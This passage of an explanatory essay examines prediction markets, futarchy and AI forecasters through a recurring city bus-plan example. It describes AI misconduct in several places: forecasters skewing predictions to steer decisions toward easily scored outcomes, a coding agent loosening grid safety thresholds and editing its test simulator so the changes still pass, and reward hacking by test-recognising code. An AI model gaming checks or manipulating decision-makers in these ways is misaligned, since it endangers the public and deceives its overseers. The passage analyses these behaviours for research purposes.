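The first comes from the training data. Suppose cities usually put speed cameras at their most dangerous junctions. The records will show more injuries where there are cameras, and a model that learns only to predict the records will forecast more injuries if the city installs one. A capable model may account for why the cameras are there. But the question is still ambiguous, because the model might infer from "if the council adopts plan A" that the council has seen a reassuring report. The city can reduce the ambiguity by asking what would happen if it drew lots and plan A came up. It can ask this without holding a draw, but without some real draws it will struggle to check the model's answers.

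The second problem is that the model may have an incentive to steer people's decisions. If developers score the model on accuracy, and only the chosen action produces a result, the model can score better by getting people to choose the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model is honest, people choose the first action and its expected score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for the first action and still reports 25% for the second, people choose the second, and its expected score rises to −0.56, because a 25% chance is less uncertain than an even one.

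Developers needn't intend to reward this. Hudson points out that it could happen if they keep whichever version of a model scores best in use, or if a model trained on old data has learned to search for high-scoring answers and then detects that its answers affect events. LawZero's training rules exclude the first case, but they don't specify for the Predictor which kind of "if" the user means.

#### Paying the forecaster in results

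*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) examines how to pay an expert so that they recommend the best action and honestly forecast its result, when the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. It proposes giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome.

In the bus example, suppose each share pays $1 for every 100 points of the city's score. The city sells shares at a steadily rising price, starting from zero. An AI that recommends plan A and expects it to score 600 will buy until the price reaches $6, and the point where it stops reveals its forecast. If the number of shares on offer rises in step with the price, its expected profit is

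(reported value × true value) − (reported value)² / 2

which is 18 for an honest report of 6. Exaggerating to 8 would bring in only 16. Recommending plan B, with a true value of 5, would bring in at most 12.5. The AI does best by recommending the better plan and stating its value correctly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that this is nearly all a decision-maker can get. No such rule can strictly reward honesty about anything else that might follow from the recommended action, such as the probability of a fatal crash or how much the result might vary. Any extra reward for predicting these details would tempt the expert to recommend actions with predictable results. In one of their examples, the best action leads to several equally likely outcomes and a bad action leads to one certain outcome, so an expert rewarded for accuracy prefers to recommend the bad action.

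With several experts, the rule must also stop anyone from profiting when the project goes badly. Under futarchy, by contrast, the bus driver could profit by betting against plan A.

Owning shares in the score gives the forecaster a stake in the city's values, which is a drawback for a split design. The AI now has a reason to care whether an injury counts for 100 hours or 200, which it wouldn't have if it were paid only for accuracy. It would also gain from anything that raised the *measured* score, including an undercount of injuries. The city doesn't have to write down its values in advance, since it can judge the results afterwards and pay accordingly. But Hudson warns that this fails if the outcome changes what people value or their ability to report it honestly. The arrangement also gives the council only a recommendation and a single number, when it may want to see the expected injuries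 and hours for each plan and choose for itself.

#### Two models instead of one

Hudson's alternative uses at least two models to keep the forecasts separate from the values. Each model's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A model then gains nothing by steering people towards a predictable action, because the other models' accuracy rises by the same amount. The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any model gives for it.

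If the two actions have 50% and 25% chances of success but both models report only 20% for the first, people choose the second and both models score zero. If one model switches to the honest 50%, people choose the first action. The honest model's expected score is then −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the honest model gains 0.22 and the other loses the same amount. Hudson proved that, in every stable outcome, people choose the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and the models' forecasts for that action are honest. In toy-environment experiments, training models this way made them more accurate and removed manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

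The main proof assumes that every model has the true probabilities. Real models have different information, and a decision-maker who always believes the most favourable forecast will sometimes act on an error, even when no model misreports its estimate. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are also less reliable. A model gets no reward for making them accurate, although if its forecast for one of these actions is far too pessimistic, a rival may be able to gain by getting people to choose that action.

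## Can people or AIs with a stake bend the forecasts?

The expert who lied about wind power did so only to earn more from the market, but other people care about the decision itself. A bus company that will win the contract to run plan A if the plan is chosen has a reason to buy in plan A's market whatever it thinks of the plan, and it may accept a loss there. A *manipulator* is a trader or forecaster who gains from moving an estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. Researchers disagree about how much harm manipulators do, and Hanson has argued that they usually make prices more accurate.

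### How a manipulator could improve a price

The early laboratory evidence was reassuring. In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran markets in an asset that was worth one of three amounts. They ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders together had enough information to work out the answer. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) says the manipulation was ineffective because the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it.

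*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watched the market. Each trader had a clue, right two times out of three, about whether an asset would pay 0 or 100. Observers had no clues and earned money for guessing the value correctly. Manipulators earned a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a particular target value. They tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate. However, the incentive to manipulate was fairly weak. Each manipulator paid for their own trading losses while all of them shared the benefit, so each would have preferred to leave the manipulation to the others.

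*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a theory of why manipulation might fail more generally. Suppose everyone knows that the bus company wants a high price for plan A, but not how badly. Other traders expect it to buy 300 contracts for this reason alone, so if it buys exactly 300, the price stays the same. If it buys 500, they mistake some of the extra purchases for good news about the plan, and the price rises. If it buys only 100, they take this as bad news, and the price falls. The company can therefore move the price on a particular occasion, but the errors average out to zero. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains this distinction in reply to the worry that coal and oil companies would rig a market on climate change.

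The company's purchases also attract better-informed traders, because anyone who finds out what plan A is really worth can profit at the company's expense. Hanson and Oprea adapted a standard model of trading by the economist Albert Kyle. In a simple version of that model, if *k* traders research the plan and learn its true value,

Profit of each researcher = V × N / (√k × (k + 1))

Typical error in the final price = V / √(k + 1)

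V is how far the price would typically be from the true value if nobody did any research. N is the typical amount of unpredictable trading unrelated to the plan's value. Suppose V is $20 and the research costs $600.

| Unpredictable trading | Profit with 1 researcher | Each of 2 | Each of 3 | Number who find it worthwhile | Typical price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 contracts | $1,000 | $471 | $289 | 1 | $14.10 |
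| 200 contracts | $2,000 | $943 | $577 | 2 | $11.50 |

If the company's unpredictable purchases double N, a second trader can afford to do the research, and the price becomes more accurate. If the number of traders doing research were fixed, the error would stay the same, because those traders would trade more to take advantage of the company's purchases.

The argument needs some strong assumptions. The researchers must have enough money, since in this example they together trade almost three times as many contracts once the company arrives. Hanson and Oprea's earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. Real traders might avoid positions that large. Somebody must also be able to discover the truth at a reasonable cost, and the company can't know much more about the plan than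 they do. Finally, the other traders need a roughly correct idea of how much the company wants to raise the price. If they don't suspect it, they won't discount its purchases. Hanson acknowledges in *Rah Price Manipulators* that the theory is no guarantee, but thinks it creates a reasonable presumption that rich manipulators wouldn't be a disaster.

### A rich manipulator who knows the answer

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favor manipulators. Eight traders bought and sold a share that paid 100 if an event called "Black" occurred and nothing if "White" did. Each had a clue that was right two times out of three. A separate group of forecasters watched the market and divided a budget between the two events. In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator who knew the true outcome joined the market with a third of all the cash. The manipulator's trading profits and losses didn't count,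 and their only earnings came from the money forecasters put on the wrong event, up to $12.50 a round.

The researchers compared each round's average price with the probability implied by all eight clues. If six of the eight pointed to Black, for example, the probability of Black was 94%. In two sessions without manipulators, the correlation between prices and these probabilities was 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Extra cash alone doesn't explain the drop, because the second session without manipulators gave traders as much cash in total as the manipulated market had. Forecasters who were new to the experiment did worse than if they had ignored the market, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the true outcome.

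The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds they played, even though they had no reason to try. In Hanson and Oprea's model, manipulators lose money to better-informed traders, and those losses pay for the traders' research. Here the manipulator was the best-informed person in the market and the others had no way to learn more, so this mechanism couldn't correct the price.

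Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy and sell, so the balance of unfilled offers still pointed towards the truth, and the most successful forecasters paid attention to it. Trading was also heavier with a manipulator present, at about 26 trades a round instead of 16, which could serve as a warning. A manipulator who knew that people were watching these signs could presumably fake them. The experiment shows that a market can fail completely under these conditions, but it had only one session of each kind, so the collapse from 0.69 to 0.02 may partly reflect one unusual group of traders.

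### When people stop trusting a good price

Manipulators can also do damage by making people suspicious. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders, four managers, and a contract for each of three possible states of the world. Earlier experiments had mostly used a single asset, whose price didn't fully reveal what the traders knew even without manipulation. Prices revealed this information much better with three contracts.

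After watching the trading, the managers voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 units if the chosen policy suited the true state and lost 400 if it was wrong. They could also vote for the status quo, which earned 100, so following the market made sense only if they thought it was at least 62.5% likely to be right. In some rounds, two of the traders stood to gain 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Everyone knew whether these manipulators were active in half the sessions, while in the other half the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they were.

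| Manipulators active? | Did managers know? | Highest price was correct | Votes that followed the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 89% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 58% |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices were as reliable as in the first row, and managers would have earned 374 units on average by always following them, but their actual votes earned only 237. With manipulators active, prices were less reliable but still worth following, and managers with a reasonable amount of trust in them would have earned 130 to 230 units on average. The actual managers earned less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market, because they often voted against the highest price.

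Futarchy would avoid this mistake, since nobody could overrule the price out of suspicion. But in 5 of the 14 sessions, the status quo did better than the market's choice when manipulators were active, and an automatic rule would have followed the market anyway. Choo and colleagues found some signs that managers could tell which markets were trustworthy, because managers followed the price more often in the sessions where it was always informative, though fourteen sessions are too few to be sure.

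### When the price makes the decision

In both experiments, people decided what to do with the prices, but in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017), a computer program followed the prices automatically. The program was meant to draw a black ball from one of two urns, each containing either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. It ran a market on each urn, drew from the one with the higher price, and cancelled all bets on the other. The traders knew what was in both urns. They had no outside interest in the draw but, like the expert on solar and wind, they could sometimes earn more by pushing down the price of the better urn so that the program drew from the worse one.

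In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone. The worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time when the price decided which urn the program drew from, compared with 17.4% when the program drew from both and traders had nothing to gain from manipulating prices. Manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty, so most people seem to have missed the opportunity or declined it. An AI trained to maximise its trading profits would be more likely to take it.

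A second experiment put 186 people into pairs, so that either trader could undo the other's manipulation. The difference disappeared, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates the problem. But the estimated effect on price errors was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5 points, so an effect as large as the first experiment's 5.7 points is still possible. The result is also weak evidence about the bus company, which would have an outside stake. The paper cites another experiment by two of the same researchers in which traders with an outside interest in the decision did manipulate the decision.

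### Small trades that last for months

People have long tried to manipulate prediction markets. Politicians have bet on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger, and a party in Berlin once urged its supporters to buy its contracts before a state election. Studies of such cases generally found that prices soon returned to their earlier levels. But nobody knows what prices would have been without the manipulation, so it is hard to be certain that its effect had gone.

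Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used random bets to test whether manipulation has a lasting effect on prices. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 yes-or-no questions on Manifold, the mostly play-money platform that Geodesic used to choose its research. They bought "yes" in a random third of the markets until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another third until it fell by 5 points, and left the rest alone. The bets contained no information about the answers, so the 10-point gap between the first two groups should have closed if traders were correcting mistakes.

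| Time since the bet | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half the effect remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders learning from the price. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 40% chance, and a manipulator pushes the price from 40% to 45%. If the trader mistakes the change for evidence and gives the new price as much weight as their own opinion, they will raise their estimate to 42.5% and stop selling when the price falls to that level, leaving half of the increase in place.

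If this is right, manipulation should be less effective where people have another source of estimates, and it seems to be. After a week, the gap was 5.3 points for questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 7.7 points for the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Markets with many traders also recovered faster. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the effect disappeared in a week, compared with 25% across all markets.

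Bets can distort prices for days even when real money is at stake. In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi made 110 bets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars, moving each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The effect on prices seemed to fade faster than in the first experiment, but it was still there six days later, when the data for the full sample ended.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders each in the main experiment. A shock of 5 points is small enough to look like an honest opinion, while a much larger one might arouse suspicion. A typical bet still shifted the price by nearly 3 points after 60 days, which could easily change a close decision but not a clear one, such as a choice between contracts at $60 and $50.

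### What it costs to hold a false price

These results are less contradictory than they look. To keep a price wrong, a manipulator has to buy from everyone who wants to sell at that price:

Cost of manipulation = (false price − true value) × number of contracts that others sell

Manipulation is expensive if other traders know the true value and have the money to act on it. In the 2006 experiment, they at least knew the direction of the bias. In Deck and colleagues' study, the traders had only weak clues, while the manipulator knew the answer, had four times as much cash as any of them and didn't care about losses. On Manifold, the traders didn't know about the experiment, and many of the markets had too few traders for anyone to bother correcting a 5-point error.

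The formula leaves out what the manipulator gains, and this is where a market that makes decisions differs from one that only informs people. A bus contract may be worth millions even if the market on it attracts only a few thousand dollars. Called-off bets make the problem worse, because the bus company gets its money back whenever the manipulation fails. (The company could also tamper with the injury count after the buses start running, but that corrupts the outcome instead of the forecast.)

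### Does futarchy need a gatekeeper?

A 2026 post on the forum Ethereum Research, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, applies this reasoning to organisations that choose proposals by their effect on a token's price, as MetaDAO does. Its main example is a consultant who asks for $1 million from the treasury for work the organisation doesn't need. Traders think the token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. A proposal passes if the PASS price is at least 2% higher than the FAIL price, so the consultant has to hold the PASS price at $1.02.

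At that price, the consultant loses $0.04 on every token they buy, so buying 25 million tokens would use up the $1 million. If other people will sell only 10 million, holding the price costs 10 million × $0.04 = $400,000, and the consultant makes $600,000. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels the trades and the consultant loses only the cost of submitting it.

People who dislike the proposal can sell their PASS tokens, but unlike voting against it, selling means giving up their share in the organisation if it passes. Someone who thinks the token is worth $1.20 won't sell it for $1.02 just because a bad proposal will make it worth slightly less. An exchange can help by letting people who own no tokens bet against the proposal, though they take a risk because the consultant may know something good about the plan that they don't.

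This risk gives proposers a reason to be vague. In another of the post's examples, a proposer keeps the details of a deal confidential. A sceptic who bets against it would gain $26,000 if the deal is as bad as it looks, but lose $60,000 if the hidden details are good. Even if the sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad, the bet's expected value is 0.6 × $26,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = −$8,400. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism fails here because the manipulator has better information than the traders meant to correct the price.

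The post describes other ways to win approval without creating value, such as promising work and delivering it only if the opposition is strong, or threatening to harm the organisation if the proposal fails. It recommends enforceable contracts, wider access to the market and randomised settlement, and argues that someone must also reject vague or abusive proposals before trading starts. But these reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block everyone else's, which is the kind of power futarchy was supposed to remove.

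A commenter on the post replied that such attacks may be more a theoretical problem than a practical one. If an organisation pays one useless consultant, people will expect it to pay others, so its token should fall by much more than the cost of the first payment. The commenter recalled a proposal for an organisation to hire a developer at an inflated salary. The hire might have cost the organisation 1% or 2% of its value, but the commenter would have valued its token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal had passed.

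This makes a large difference to the $1 million example if other traders think the same way:

| Token's value if the proposal passes | Loss on each token bought at $1.02 | Purchases that use up the $1 million | Cost if others sell 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.98 | $0.04 | 25 million | $400,000 |
| $0.95 | $0.07 | 14.3 million | $700,000 |
| $0.90 | $0.12 | 8.3 million | $1.2 million |

At a 10% discount, the attack is no longer profitable. The post's author answered that the organisation judges each proposal by the same rule, so passing one needn't cause it to pass the next. If approval reveals that the organisation was already easy to exploit, the discount is a form of decision selection bias, and randomised settlement would remove both the bias and the protection the discount gives. Approval might also encourage attackers, but it would alert defenders too. Many holders might keep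 their tokens even at a 10% discount because they already think the market price is too low.

The author seems right that nobody should rely on this discount. But the example doesn't show that successful attacks would be common, and the person who spent $250,000 trying to push through a purchase of cheap tokens on MetaDAO failed. The arithmetic also suggests a partial defence that needs less judgment than a gatekeeper does. An organisation could cap each payment at the cost of manipulating the market at its usual trading volume. It would also need a rule to stop proposers from splitting a large request into smaller ones.

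### Forecasts that change what they predict

An AI forecaster with no money at stake and no interest in the decision might still gain by influencing the world, because its score depends on what happens and people may act on its forecasts. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts.

Suppose a city publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a crash at a busy junction each month, and drivers slow down when the estimate is high. If the AI reports a probability *p*, the true chance of a crash becomes

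f(p) = 0.5 − 0.5p

A forecast of 50% is wrong because drivers believe it, which makes the true chance only 25%. The only forecast that stays true after publication is 1/3, since f(1/3) = 1/3. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty because they match what the forecaster believes after making the forecast.

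The usual scoring rules no longer reward this kind of honesty. An AI that reports 1/3 has an expected Brier score of 0.222 (lower is better). If it reports 37.5%, the true chance of a crash falls to 31.25% and its expected score improves to 0.219. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also moves the chance of a crash further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

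In this case the AI's exaggeration makes the roads slightly safer. Oesterheld and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Frightened readers withdraw their money, so the forecast tends to fulfil itself:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

| Forecast | True chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
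|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI scored on accuracy would choose none of the three honest forecasts here. Even with no wish to harm banks, it would announce that a run is certain, because that announcement nearly always causes a run and so gets the best possible score.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in ordinary cases can fail in this way, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 100% is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. The possible error shrinks as the forecast has less influence on events, so the problem matters much less for a forecast that few people read.

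#### Possible remedies

A better scoring rule can help in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a question has only two possible answers and the forecast has limited influence, a rule can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as the designer wants. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that also includes audits.

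Developers could also train the AI without rewarding it for its influence. After each month, they would adjust it to match what happened, as if the forecast had not affected the result. At the junction, an AI that starts by forecasting 50% sees crashes 25% of the time, so it moves to 25%. Drivers then relax and the crash rate rises to 37.5%. After the AI raises its forecast to match, the rate falls to 31.25%, and the forecasts gradually settle at 1/3. LawZero's consequence-invariant training has a similar aim. Oesterheld and colleagues found that several methods of this kind, as well as prediction markets, lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point.

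But honesty doesn't always determine which forecast to publish. In the bank example, the same procedure would end at 10% if it started at 50%, and at 90% if it started at 70%. Both forecasts are honest, but one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other probably destroys it. Choosing between them requires a value judgment. A newspaper that wants to leave such judgments to others might have to avoid publishing forecasts with more than one fixed point.

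Another option is to ask for conditional forecasts, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines. The city could ask for the chance of a crash if drivers go at their usual speed and the chance if they slow down. Publishing these forecasts may change how people drive, but it needn't make either forecast wrong. The AI might still skew its forecasts to steer drivers towards whichever behaviour has more predictable results, as it could with a choice between two bus plans.

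A stricter remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody acted on. Each month, a program randomly picks 1 in 20 junctions, hides the AI's forecasts for them from everyone until the month is over, then scores those forecasts. The city publishes the rest, and the AI gets no score for them. The AI doesn't know which forecasts will stay hidden, so its best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

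Suppose the chance of an accident at a junction is 50% when drivers see no forecast. The AI reports 50%, drivers slow down, and the true chance drops to 25%. The 50% forecast is useful to a driver who wants to know how dangerous the junction is at normal speeds, but a hospital deciding how many ambulances to keep ready needs the 25% figure. The method also requires many similar questions because it discards most of the feedback, so it would work for 400 junctions but not for a single bank. And the hidden forecasts have to stay hidden from drivers, who will react if another copy of the same AI publishes a forecast for the same junction.

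### Forecasters that share a model

The last problem, shared mistakes, could affect most of these safeguards. Markets and panels of forecasters are useful partly because people make different mistakes. Ten AI systems may make the same mistake if they share an underlying model, training data or a developer.

If each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of σ and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

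σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Suppose ten AI systems estimate the injuries from plan A, each with a typical error of 2 injuries a week. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by 0.63. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will typically be wrong by 1.81, which is hardly better than asking one system. Adding a thousand more systems would not bring the error below 1.79. The council might well feel more confident than it should because the ten forecasts agree closely. Likewise, the two AI systems that gave 7% and 8.8% for halving the rate of colds would be less reassuring if they relied on the same underlying model.

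A market of AI traders has the same weakness. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on someone noticing that the price is wrong and betting against it. If most of the money is bet according to one model's forecasts, an error in those forecasts distorts the market price, and nobody with much money bets against it. A manipulator who discovers what kind of news report misleads the model could also shift the bets of all its copies at once, without placing any bets.

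Hudson's remedy would also fail with copies of the same model. It relies on one model being able to gain by giving a more honest forecast than the other, but two copies that always give the same answer both score zero whatever they report, so the rule gives them no reason to be honest.

The developer may also have a stake. A company that makes forecasting software might own shares in the bus company and train its model to favour plan A. Grading would be unlikely to reveal this if the bias were rare. Suppose the model answers 300 questions, and on 3 of them it reports a 60% chance of a good result when its own estimate is 30%. Each distorted answer adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected Brier score for that question, but the average over all 300 questions rises by only 0.0009, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

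The city can partly protect itself by getting forecasts from several developers and checking whether their errors on past questions tend to coincide. It can also grade forecasts separately on questions where a developer has a stake, although there may be too few of these to reveal much. Keeping some human traders in the market would also help, even if they are less accurate on average, as long as they don't all rely on the same AI system.

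## What happens when the measured objective is optimised hard?

The forum post *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* asks why people who would be afraid to let an AI maximise a metric are often happy to let a government do it. In both cases, people express their values in a metric as well as they can, and an optimiser looks for ways to raise it without accounting for anything else.

The post uses GDP as an example. GDP counts only paid work, so a parent who looks after their own child adds nothing to it. If two neighbours pay each other $20,000 a year to mind each other's children, GDP rises by $40,000, although the children get no more care than before. If a futarchy's welfare metric were based on GDP and someone proposed a tax credit for paid childcare, traders would correctly predict that the credit would raise GDP, and it would become law. The post still describes GDP per person as one of the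 best measures of how a country is doing, but predicts that it will become unreliable once a government pushes hard to increase it.

### Is a government safer than an AI?

Some commenters replied that a futarchy would have fewer options than a powerful AI, that it would move only as fast as people do, and that people would ignore its more ridiculous recommendations. The point about options seems the strongest. In Hanson's design, people write the proposals and pay a fee for each one, so the markets test only ideas that somebody thought of. An AI planner can search thousands of plans, including many that no person would consider. This difference would shrink if AI systems wrote the proposals as well as betting on them.

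Slowness helps only if people can see the harm. A law forcing everyone to have their brain's pleasure centres stimulated would cause an uproar, however much it raised a happiness metric. The childcare credit probably wouldn't cause one, because the official figures would improve every year.

Other commenters pointed out that voters could keep correcting a futarchy's metric, while a superintelligent AI might receive its goals only once. This difference is important if nobody can change the AI's goals, but developers often retrain today's AI systems, and governments can be slow to replace a statistic that makes them look good. In both cases, the danger depends on whether people notice a problem before it does serious damage, and whether the optimiser gains by preventing them from correcting it.

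Letting people overrule the market would also make its prices less reliable. One commenter, who had written about confounding in prediction markets, warned that traders would then bet on what happens *if nobody intervenes*. For example, if officials vetoed a bus plan whenever a late inspection found a dangerous junction, the plan's price would be subject to decision selection bias. A veto that officials rarely used would distort prices little, but it probably wouldn't stop the childcare credit either.

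### How accurate forecasts can make a bad metric worse

Suppose the bus company offers the city a third plan. Plan C would injure 5 people a week, but passengers would have to report injuries in person at the depot, and only one of the five would do so. The council's metric still subtracts 100 hours for each *recorded* injury.

| Plan | Hours saved | Actual injuries | Recorded injuries | Score with actual injuries | Measured score |
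|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 3 | 3 | 600 | 600 |
| B | 600 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| C | 900 | 5 | 1 | 400 | 800 |

A forecaster who overlooks the reporting rule will expect plan C to produce 5 recorded injuries and a score of 400, so the city will choose plan A. A better forecaster will correctly predict a measured score of 800, and the city will choose plan C. The more accurate forecast leaves residents 200 points worse off, even though the measured score at the end of the year will match it exactly.

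Bad forecasts are no protection, since they lead to bad choices even when the metric is good. Accurate forecasts could also help the council. If officials ask a separate forecaster how many people plan C will injure and how many of those injuries will be recorded, the answers will be 5 and 1. An AI rewarded only for the measured score has no incentive to report that difference.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

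*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) lists cases such as schools that teach to the test and hospitals that reclassify patients to improve their results. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes four forms.

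| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | The city expands the bus route with the fewest injuries last year, and this year its record is closer to average |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it | Shorter stops save passengers time until they are too short for older people to board |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal | Rich towns have more bus shelters and happier residents, so a poor town builds shelters and its residents are no happier |
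| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | The bus company makes injuries hard to report |

Better data and forecasts reduce the regressional form. If the real differences between routes are about as large as the random errors in measuring them, a route that scores 40 points above average will typically be only 20 points better than average. Halving the typical error would raise this to 32. But in the other three examples, even a perfect forecast of the measure doesn't help. Knowing exactly how many shelters a policy would produce, for instance, would not make the residents any happier.

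### Leaving out something people value

Some metrics fail because they leave out something people value entirely. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models a person who values several goods that compete for limited resources, and an AI agent whose objective includes only some of those goods. To keep raising its score on that objective, the agent takes resources from the goods that the objective leaves out.

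Suppose the city has 100 hours of bus service a day to divide between main roads and outlying estates. Residents' welfare is ln(hours on main roads) + ln(hours on the estates), but the AI's metric counts only service on main roads.

| Hours on main roads (the metric) | Hours on the estates | Residents' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
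| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At first the AI helps, because the main roads started with too little service. This early improvement makes the metric look trustworthy. After 50 hours, every further gain in the metric makes residents worse off, and their welfare falls without limit as the estates lose their last buses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely makes welfare arbitrarily low.

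The loss would be limited if large amounts of one good could make up for losing another. If welfare were the sum of the square roots instead, for example, moving all the buses to the main roads would lower it only from 14.1 to 10. The problem also disappears if the goods don't compete. More reliable engines, for example, would improve service everywhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the person could do better by updating the objective as the results came in, which in this example means stepping in soon after the even split.

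### How much information does a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that depend only on the outcomes of an AI's actions. They ask how much designers would have to tell the AI about their preferences before it could safely optimise such an objective.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then changes the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that took random actions would be much safer, because it probably couldn't get any code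 changes accepted.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two levels of performance. The first is the best an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the world or people's preferences. The second is the result of skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences. For example, a robot with untrained controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. The researchers assume that the skilful robot does much more damage, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two levels.

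Their main theorem gives the minimum information that the objective must contain about people's preferences if the AI is to stay above the threshold:

Bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the situations the AI might face, with which it could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. It is tiny in a complicated world, because circumstances rule out most specific outcomes. The designers therefore need a long list of acceptable alternatives. D is larger when the threshold is far above what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve:

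D = v × log₂(v / u) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v) / (1 − u))

where v is the threshold and u is the average result of pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half the standard deviation of those results. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is about as much text as a novel. If p is one in a trillion, it needs 500 gigabytes.

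The theorem doesn't establish which of these is closer to reality. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. Specifying that much would be hopeless, but these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Real preferences are much more regular. Someone who learns that people hate a blackout in one town can guess that they would hate one in the next. A second theorem assumes that the AI generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the AI would probably still need an enormous amount of information. A model trained on a large share of human writing may have a better starting point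 than the second theorem assumes, if its objective uses what it has learned.

The results apply to an objective that designers fix in advance and an agent that knows its environment extremely well. Futarchy's metric isn't fixed, and a trained model may not be maximising anything when people use it. The theorem is therefore a good argument against giving a very capable optimiser a permanent objective, but a weaker one against measured objectives in general.

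### Agents that cheat on their tests

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measured objective in ways the designers didn't want. For example, a coding agent asked to write a working program might instead write one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

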